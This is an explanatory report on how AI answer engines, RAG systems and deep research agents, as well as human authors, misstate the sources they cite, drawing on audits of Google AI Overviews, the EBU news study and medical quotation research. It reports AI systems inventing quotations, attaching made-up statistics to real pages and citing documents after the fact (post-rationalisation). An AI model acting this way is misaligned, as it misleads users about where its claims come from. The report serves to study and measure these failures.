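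Rashkin and colleagues found that 99.4% of the understandable news summaries from MatchSum, a system that copies sentences, were attributable. *Extractive is not Faithful* found faults in 30.3% of copied summaries from the same news collection. The two figures measure different things, because the first excludes the 10% of MatchSum's summaries that raters couldn't understand, and the second is an average over 16 systems, some of them poor. Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters may also have been lenient, since experts tended to be more critical than they were in ambiguous cases.

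### A correct citation that the model didn't use

All of these scores compare pieces of text, so none of them shows where the model got its answer. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved document that supports the statement. The citation is correct, but the document had no influence on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for citations to documents that both support the statement and helped produce it, which is another meaning of "faithfulness".

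The researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, on real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document that the model had not cited for it. They ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the phrase.

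The model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when that document was chosen at random. The rate rose to 57% when the model had considered the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and to 55% when it had cited the document for something else. A bare phrase at the end of a document is poor evidence for a claim, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result in their abstract when they write that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage containing the added phrase in one of three artificial conditions, and it doesn't show what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalised. They also tested only one model, in a compressed version, and assumed that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. They acknowledge both limits.

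Post-rationalisation and context stripping are separate problems. A model could rely entirely on the two sentences from the trial report and still mislead the patient. It could also use information about the liver failures from its training data to warn the patient correctly, but cite a passage that doesn't mention them.

### The case for scoring against the passage

Passage-level scoring is useful because it shows which part of the system went wrong. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that if the judge is given exactly the text the model was given, any unsupported claim comes from the model and not from the search step. In the trial example, the model more or less followed its instructions, so marking it down for a section it never received would lead the developer to fix the wrong component.

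Checking an answer against only its retrieved passages is also cheap. It needs no reference answers, and Bal and Puhan generated 1,500 answers and scored them on four metrics for about $11. Ten of their chunks total at most 5,120 tokens, while a 16,000-word thesis has roughly 21,000, so a judge that reads the whole thesis processes about four times as much text. The added cost matters less than it used to, since 21,000 tokens cost well under half a cent at the 2024 price of OpenAI's small GPT-4o model.

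Nobody designed faithfulness scores to test how a system splits documents into passages. They become misleading when a company presents a score of 0.95 as evidence that its answers reflect its sources.

Some citation checkers do read the whole source. *SemanticCite* (2025) argues that they need to, because a paper's abstract rarely contains the population limits, experimental conditions and caveats that determine whether a citation is fair. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) takes its evidence from the full text of the cited paper and has a category for claims that go beyond it, such as over-generalisations. But even when a checker reads the full text, its scoring can hide the problem. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) reads the complete paper and marks overstated claims as "partially supported", but the reported support rate counts them together with the fully supported ones.

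Other checkers are designed to focus on the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) instructs its judge to assess the specific pages cited from a legal case, not the case in general. This catches citations to a case that is merely on the right topic. *AtomCite* (2026) loads up to two pages on either side of the cited one, but uses them only to suggest a better page number when the claim fails on the cited page. If page nine supports a claim and page ten retracts it, a citation to page nine passes without the checker consulting page ten.

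### A test for context stripping

A direct test would judge each claim twice, once against the retrieved passage and once against the whole document, with the same judge and the same instructions. There are four possible results:

| | Document supports the claim | Document doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage supports it** | No problem found | Context stripping |
| **Passage doesn't support it** | The passage lacked something, as with Ann Veneman | The model's own error |

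The rate of context stripping would be:

claims supported by the passage but not by the document / claims supported by the passage

For the trial answer, that is 1/2. The passage is part of the document, so in principle the extra text can only remove support by contradicting or limiting what the passage says. But judge models make mistakes, probably more of them in long documents, so a sound version of the test would need controls. Judging every claim against the passage a second time would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Padding the passage with unrelated text to the document's length would show the effect of length alone. People would then need to read the claims on which the passage and document verdicts differ, and check answers that passed both for harmful omissions.

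No published study appears to have run this test. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a similar paired design, but varied what the model read rather than what the judge read. They gave 39 models the same questions with two versions of a text, one of which lacked the key information. Most models were too ready to answer. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered 23% of the questions when the information was missing and declined 7.5% when it was there.

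The closest result comes from *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compared ordinary RAG with a system that answers from wiki pages a language model compiled from the source PDFs. An early version reported that 40.2% of the wiki system's cited claims were supported, against 18.9% for RAG. The researchers then scored the claims again, this time showing the judge the full passages. The claims, instructions and judge model stayed the same, but 57 of the 132 RAG verdicts (43%) changed, and RAG came out ahead on supported claims.

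That is a large change for a step that only gave the judge more of the same passages. The study didn't check claims against the original PDFs, and the paper states that its scores do not measure fidelity to the original source. A claim that matches a wiki page passes even if the page misreports the PDF.

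## How often do AI systems misstate the sources they cite?

A 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews found that 11% of claims lacked proper support in the pages Google cited. Another audit that year, which used medical questions, estimated the share at about 43%. Both figures include invented facts and links to the wrong page, so neither shows how often context stripping occurs. But the auditors compared answers with whole web pages, so they could catch errors that the passage-level scores in the previous section miss.

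### 98,020 claims from Google

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, and the overviews cited a median of eight pages. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single facts. The model compared each fact with the full text of every cited page they had downloaded, and gave the fact one of five labels.

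| Label | Meaning | Example from the study | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim. | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms. | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict. | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (Another page gives 2023.) | 1.4% |
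| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim. | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It only loops around it.) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim. | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11%. "Omitted" means that the cited pages lack the claim, not that the overview left out context. No label covers a claim that is supported by a page but misleading without the sentence next to it. For example, "No serious side effects were seen in the first month", from the fictional drug trial, would count as Clear.

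The Oscars example is a small case of lost context. The page that gave 10:30 p.m. was about the 2025 ceremony. Another page put the usual length at about three and a half hours, so the time was a reasonable guess for 2026, but a reader could easily think a source had announced it. Xu and colleagues count Vague claims like this one as consistent with their sources.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98 of them. The other two were too lenient. But when Grok split a sample of 100 overviews into separate facts, it missed 273, about one in six. Missed facts were never compared with the cited pages.

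The 11% probably overstates Google's errors. The researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social sites, so a claim that came from a video could count as unsupported. They calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if the uncollected pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported. Google also takes its weather forecasts from a live feed, and the temperature on the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly for this reason.

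The failure rate is higher when the same data are counted by overview instead of by claim. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. Two studies could therefore report 11% and 58% for equally accurate systems if one counted claims and the other counted whole answers.

### The same product on medical questions

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with marking schemes written by doctors. The AI overviews Google returned contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check about half of them against a cited page. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The rest were mostly headings, conversational text, or statements whose cited page the researchers couldn't read.

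HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter model that specialises in checking statements against documents, classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

HallOumi was too strict. When people rechecked 100 statements, they accepted 67%, while HallOumi accepted 54%. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a wide uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%.

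It isn't clear why this audit found so many more failures. The subject alone can't explain it, because health was the best category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims passing. (Agnoli and colleagues describe that study's searches as non-medical, but 278 of them were in the health category.) However, only 74 of those health searches produced an overview, and the study's searches were generally much simpler than the HealthBench questions. Three-quarters of the searches had three words or fewer, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this made a difference, but their main conclusions held for a subset of 1,714 shorter questions, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

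The choice of judge probably matters a lot. Agnoli and colleagues mention that Oumi had earlier evaluated AI Overviews with the same HallOumi model and found support for 67% of claims, which is closer to their own figure than to the 89% from Grok. The two judges also seem to have worked from different evidence. Grok could use any page that the overview cited, while HallOumi apparently checked each statement only against the pages attached to it. A true statement with a link to the wrong page would therefore pass with Grok and fail with HallOumi. Measuring how much of the gap comes from Google would require running both judges on the same overviews.

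The medical audit also gives some evidence on omissions. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' marking schemes, which list what a good answer should include and avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. These scores don't directly measure context stripping, because the doctors wrote their schemes for the questions, not for the pages that Google later cited. If an overview lacks a warning, the scores don't show whether the cited page contained it.

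How well the cited pages supported an overview had almost no relation to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations, including that Google's model may write its answer first and then find pages to match. Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour, called post-rationalisation, in Command R+.

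### A direct test of snippets

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether copied snippets had lost necessary context. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit, which in May 2026 were the top three open-source deep research systems on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports with citations.

All three systems divide the work similarly. A searcher finds web pages and shortens them, either by copying snippets or by writing summaries. A researcher writes notes from this material, with citations. An orchestrator then assembles the notes into a report, although in MS-Agent a separate reporter writes the first draft, chapter by chapter.

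A judge model, GPT-5 mini, is asked whether the source document supports the whole snippet. If the answer is no, the snippet is labeled "missing context". The approach builds on *Extractive is not Faithful*, the study of copied summaries described earlier. Wan and Bansal worked on both papers.

The judge rejected 3.8% of 189 snippets from AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 snippets from MS-Agent. Each rate represents about seven snippets, so the difference could easily be due to chance. TrajectoryKit's searcher writes only summaries, so it had no snippets to test.

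These rates are far below the 30.3% of copied summaries that *Extractive is not Faithful* found to have faults. Some of the gap is expected, because a snippet can keep neighbouring sentences together. But the snippet test is also easy to pass. The judge's instructions define full support as most of the information being "supported by or extracted from the documents". A snippet always comes from its document, so a judge that follows this wording literally should accept almost any accurate copy. It could accept "No serious side effects were seen" from the drug trial even after reading about the liver failures, because the instructions don't require it to consider what someone would conclude from the snippet alone.

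The figures of 3.8% and 6.4% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody has checked. Hirsch and colleagues did compare their automatic method with human judgement on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreements. The method matched the human label for 76% of the sentences. Its kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first two people had a kappa of 0.71 with each other.

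All 50 sentences were written by an agent, so this check didn't cover the snippet label. Each system had only about seven rejected snippets, so seven wrong verdicts could double the rate or bring it to zero.

### What happens when agents combine documents

Hirsch and colleagues found much higher error rates in most of the text that agents wrote themselves. The table shows the share of sampled snippets or sentences with a mistake. The judge compared each one only with the material the agent had received, so it didn't count errors that were already in that material.

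| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The snippet row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because a snippet can fail only by missing context. A written sentence can fail because its input doesn't fully support it, because it relies on input without a citation, or because its own citations are missing or incomplete. Citation errors explain only a small part of the gap, though. Unsupported claims made up 79% of the mistakes in the AI-Q researcher's notes, so roughly 56% of the sentences sampled from those notes weren't fully supported by their input.

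MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had a mistake rate of 0.9%, lower than the rate for its copied snippets, even though GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system, wrote the summaries. So rewriting doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Agents have more trouble when they have to combine several pages and keep track of which page each fact came from.

The agents also used different models, which makes it harder to isolate the cause. AI-Q uses a small open-weight model as its researcher and a frontier model as its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, for everything, and its one-page summaries had far more mistakes than MS-Agent's. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try the same model in every role. A system built entirely on the best models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

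### Tracing an error back to its origin

A mistake in a researcher's notes does no harm if the orchestrator never uses it, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the finished reports. They began with sentences that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each sentence, they checked whether the orchestrator had introduced the problem. If the orchestrator had accurately passed on what it received, they checked the agent that supplied the text, and so on until they found where the problem began or reached a web page.

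In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with the researcher, 0.4% with the searcher's summaries and none with snippets. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors and the reporter introduced the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced all the errors.

The AI-Q result looks odd at first because the researcher had a much higher mistake rate than the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the notes never reach the report. The method is also biased towards blaming the orchestrator, because it tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake. If a sentence contains a fact the researcher invented and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the dropped citation counts. To trace mistakes, the method must also identify which input text supports each sentence, and it agreed with people on this 75% of the time.

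About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than content. In one, the orchestrator correctly repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but left out the link to the letter, so readers couldn't check it. Other errors were worse, such as when the searcher invented a claim that the researcher and orchestrator then repeated without changing it.

Citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that the cited sources support, was 58.7% for AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% for MS-Agent's and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit's. Some of MS-Agent's failures are formatting errors, in which its reports cite a note's internal ID instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious, because its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real pages that didn't contain them. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's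 on the benchmark's measure of overall quality, so that measure evidently does little to detect false citations.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepTRACE, another audit of deep research agents, found citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%, which also suggests large differences between systems. It also describes a case in which ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The papers were on the right topic, so an error like this is hard to spot without opening them.

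Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
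| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points. Hirsch and colleagues call this gain substantial, but the standard errors on the recall figures are between three and four points, so a good part of it could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using snippets is more convincing.

The snippet result favours copied text, at least over notes from an unreliable researcher, but it doesn't establish whether readers were misled less often. If the orchestrator accurately repeats a snippet that omits the source's caveat, the sentence can still count towards citation recall. The tracing can miss such sentences too, because it starts only from sentences that lack support.

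### What journalists found in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

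These percentages count whole answers, so they shouldn't be compared with the 11% figure for Google's overviews, which counts individual claims. One bad sentence is enough to put an answer into the 45%. The definition of a sourcing problem is also broad enough to include answers that provide no sources.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The wording of the questions may have contributed, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which an ordinary user wouldn't usually add. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other sites or to nothing.

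Among the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. Some quotations seem to have been entirely made up. Others were close to the original but changed some of the words. A British union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions". In another answer, Perplexity quoted a statement that Türkiye had not met the criteria for joining the EU, when the original was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". In one case, ChatGPT quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal correctly but attributed it to President Zelensky.

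The journalists checked whether a quotation matched its source and named the right speaker, so an accurate quotation could pass even if it had lost its context. The 14% comes from a separate question about whether the answer gave enough context for a non-expert. It includes any missing background, whether or not the cited article contained it. For example, one of Gemini's answers about how long Vladimir Putin had been president left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay on, but it cited only Russian government sites, which didn't mention those changes either.

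Some of the clearest cases of context stripping appear under other headings in the EBU study:

- **A lost date.** In answer to a question about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The BBC article it cited was from 2006. The EBU discusses this under accuracy.
- **Lost signs of satire.** Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a Radio France comedy programme as though it were evidence. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column.
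- **A lost speaker.** Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact. The cited source was an interview with the politician, Alexandr Vondra.

All of these would mislead somebody, even though no source was invented. The EBU doesn't report how many answers had problems of this kind.

The BBC had run a similar study with answers from December 2024, in which 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, Nieman Lab reported. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results from the two studies, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, and problems with context had fallen from 22% to 13%. Significant context problems fell from 36% to 5% of Gemini's answers, but stayed at around 24% for Copilot and around 14% for Perplexity.

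This is evidence of improvement, but it covers only six months and comes from fairly small samples of 362 and 237 answers, collected with slightly different methods. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash in the second. Both models are now well out of date. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, still relied on the figures published in October 2025. Those figures are too old to serve as an estimate for the assistants of late 2026.

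### Starting from the quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

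The researchers chose excerpts that a traditional Google search could trace to the original article within its first three results, but the AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

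The test shows that a tool can have an article's exact words and still fail to identify their source. It did not measure how the tools use a source once they find it, because nobody asked them to explain or summarise the excerpts. The tools included Grok-2 and an early version of Grok-3, so the results describe an older generation of products.

### How much of this is lost context?

An audit can include cases of context stripping without counting them separately. The next table lists the conditions under which each audit would catch a sentence that is copied accurately but misleads because its caveat is missing.

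| Audit | Unit | Judge | When it would catch the missing caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | Grok 4.1 | A cited page contradicts the claim as the overview words it. |
| Agnoli and colleagues, citations | Cited statement | HallOumi | The judge decides that the full page doesn't support the statement. |
| Agnoli and colleagues, marking schemes | Whole answer | GPT-4.1 | A doctor listed the caveat in advance. |
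| Hirsch and colleagues, snippets | Snippet | GPT-5 mini | The judge looks beyond the fact that the words match. |
| EBU | Whole answer | Journalists | A journalist notices that the answer is incomplete or misleading. |

Other kinds of error are easier to identify. No cited page supported the instruction to keep a child awake, so the model either invented it or learned it in training. The missing Berkshire Hathaway link was purely a citation error. Faulty synthesis joins separate facts into a false claim. In the EBU study, for example, one Copilot answer combined the dispute over Elon Musk's salute with his resignation as an adviser to President Trump, wrongly implying that one had caused the other.

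Hirsch and colleagues come closest to measuring how common each of these categories is, but they cover only errors in the final reports of three systems. Unsupported claims accounted for roughly 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. Nearly all the other errors were missing or incomplete citations and reliance on uncited material. The "unsupported" group combines wholly invented claims with faulty synthesis, and may also include sentences that became too broad when an agent dropped a condition.

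In the Google data, claims labelled Incorrect or Ambiguous are the most promising place to look for context stripping, because an overview that states a rule but omits an exception given on the same page should receive one of those labels. The two labels cover 3,976 claims, or 4.1% of the total. Some are plain misreadings, such as the one about Artemis II, and some are outdated weather reports. The share of claims stripped of context could also be higher than 4.1%, because a claim that lost its date or population could be labelled Vague, like the finishing time of the Oscars, or even Clear. Xu and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare a few hundred of the 3,976 claims with the cited pages and count how many omit a condition.

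## How often do human authors misstate the sources they cite?

In medical journals, roughly one citation in six misstates its source to some degree, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). The citations studied date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none involved chatbots. This human error rate can serve as a baseline for the AI figures in the previous section, although the two are harder to compare than they appear.

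### How a quotation study works

Researchers typically draw a random sample of references from a few journals, find each cited paper and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In the better studies, two people do this independently. Researchers call a mismatch a quotation error, even though the sentence is usually a paraphrase. The figures in this section exclude misspelt names and wrong page numbers.

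Most studies then grade each error as major or minor. De Lacey and colleagues, whose 1985 work was among the earliest, gave an example of each. The major error was in an article that said immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. In the minor one, an article referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a result that first appeared elsewhere.

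Graders agree fairly well overall. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. But one study found a kappa of only 0.26 for minor errors alone, so the figures for major errors are more trustworthy.

These grades record how serious an error is, not what caused it. If an author drops a condition, one grader might call that a major error, another a minor one, and a third might accept the citation. The closest figure for lost context comes from psychology, where Cobb and colleagues examined 3,347 citing claims in leading journals. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that about 19% of those claims either omitted crucial nuances or misrepresented the research entirely. This figure does not separate omissions from misrepresentations.

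### Why the estimate fell from 25% to 17%

The same two researchers had pooled the medical studies ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), and got a much higher figure.

| | 2015 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Sample | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| All errors (95% confidence interval) | 25.4% (19.5–32.4%) | 16.9% (14.1–20.0%) |
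| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Authors don't seem to have become more careful. The newer review found no trend over time, and when Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies with their new method, the old figure dropped to 17.0%.

The denominator changed from references to citations. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that counted. Suppose an article has 50 references, cites them 78 times and gets 13 of those citations wrong. Dividing 13 by 50 references gives 26%, while dividing by 78 citations gives 17%. Many older studies divided by references. In an independent recalculation, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) counted by citation, applied one definition of error throughout and found a rate of 14.5%.

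The correction may go too far, though. In 22 of the 46 studies, the number of citations was missing, so Baethge and Jergas estimated it from the average. Those studies had a pooled error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% in the other 24. If the original researchers checked only one citation per reference, the estimated total includes citations that nobody checked, which in effect count as correct. Baethge and Jergas consider their method conservative for this reason, and the true average could well be nearer 20%.

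Error rates also vary widely between studies. In the 2015 review, they ranged from 6.7% to 83%. The newer review gives a prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which a further study's result would be expected to fall. Some of this variation presumably reflects real differences between journals, but some comes from how strict the graders were and whether they counted secondary quotations. Error rates were only slightly lower in journals with a higher impact factor, so a journal's prestige is little help to a reader.

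### The letter about hospital patients

The best-known case in medicine of writers omitting a source's condition when they cite it involves a five-sentence letter. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 people who received the drugs. They concluded that, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals, addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

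The finding therefore applied only to hospital patients with no history of addiction. The letter contained no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years for a bad back, and it didn't state how long anyone had been treated or followed. Its title, "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics", omitted both restrictions.

In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) searched for all citations of the letter up to March 2017 and found 608. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing paper had used the 1980 letter.

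- 439 papers (72.2%) used it to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted.
- 491 papers (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

Of the 608 papers that cited the letter, 439 used it as evidence that addiction was rare and 491 didn't say that the patients were in hospital, so at least 322, more than half, did both. Some of the 491 may have criticised the letter or cited it for something else, where the omission was harmless. CBS News reported that one paper described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

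Citations of the letter rose noticeably after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about long-term treatment. That is plausible, but citation counts don't measure how many doctors read the citing papers or changed their prescribing as a result. Doctors were also getting the same message from elsewhere. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. In 2017, the journal added an editor's note to the letter.

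No software had cut this letter into pieces, and at about 100 words it would fit into a single chunk at any of the default sizes described earlier. That chunk would include both "hospitalized" in the first sentence and "in hospitals" in the last. Larger chunks can't help if the writer never opens the source or ignores what is in it.

Somebody who now asks a retrieval system whether opioids are addictive when taken for back pain may get a passage from one of those 322 papers, because it matches the question better than a letter about hospital files does. A model could then report the passage accurately, cite the right paper and still repeat the error.

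### How a hypothesis became a fact

While Leung and colleagues looked at how hundreds of papers treated one source, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) followed one claim through a whole literature. The claim concerns the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

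Ten of the papers contained the relevant experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, and the six critical papers received 6%. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results, and other authors mostly didn't cite them.

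Review articles did much of the rest. A reader who traces a claim backwards, from one paper to the paper it cites and so on, follows what Greenberg calls a citation path. One review lay on 63% of all the supporting paths, and four reviews from the same research group lay on 95%, though none of them contained new data on the claim. (The number of paths, 220,553, sounds overwhelming, but it multiplies with every added link. There were only 636 supportive citations.)

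Greenberg also found that some papers changed the meaning of what they cited. One study found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Another paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating for a fact that the deposits come before other damage, although no second experiment had been done.

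The usual explanation is that authors copy the latest summary. Author A reports a result with a condition, and Author B summarises it without the condition. Author C reads B, repeats B's wording, and cites A's paper without opening it. Any summary in the chain can drop a condition, and later authors rarely restore it because they haven't read the original. A tenth author then finds nine papers that appear to support the result without its condition, although all nine depend on one experiment.

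Chen and colleagues cite a study of misprints in physics bibliographies, which estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. This is only indirect evidence that authors cite papers they haven't read, because someone can copy a reference and then read the paper.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. From about 42 million papers, they extracted 13 million citing sentences and paired each with the most similar finding in the cited paper. A model scored each match from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim, matched by field and year. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary that had cited the original. Papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower, and they scored lower still when the intermediary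 itself matched the original less closely.

This supports the copying explanation, but 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a small effect, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that anybody relied on it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the score is not an error rate. It uses only the best-matching sentence in the source, so it would miss a condition stated two paragraphs away, much like the passage-level faithfulness scores used for RAG.

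Copying can't explain everything that Greenberg found. One of the papers that presented the hypothesis as fact introduced it with the words "our previous studies demonstrated". Its authors were citing their own work, so they presumably knew what it contained. Greenberg also chose a single disputed claim to study, so the results show how a literature can go wrong but not how often it does. The method has spread beyond medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) mapped thousands of documents to find chains of citations that end in a paper that either gives no source for the claim or doesn't make it.

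### Can language models do the checking?

People have checked tens of thousands of citations in four decades, a tiny fraction of the number published. Language models could in principle check millions, but the largest recent audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers the simpler question of whether the cited works exist. It examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The Porter and Jick letter exists, so the audit wouldn't flag any of the 608 papers for citing it.

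Even that check can go badly wrong. An automated audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported finding no source for 17.0% of their citations. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the audit's own breakdown of the failures, the re-audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), concluded that the result did not hold. It warns that auditors can mistake faults in their own software for faults in the literature.

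No audit of comparable size appears to have used a language model to check whether sources support the claims that cite them, with people confirming a sample of the verdicts. Researchers are still building the tests that would show whether a model can do this. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) presents hand-labelled citations to 100 highly cited papers. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCite, a set of 1,453 citations that sorts errors into nine types. One type, over-generalisation, includes citing a finding about Twitter as a finding about all social media.

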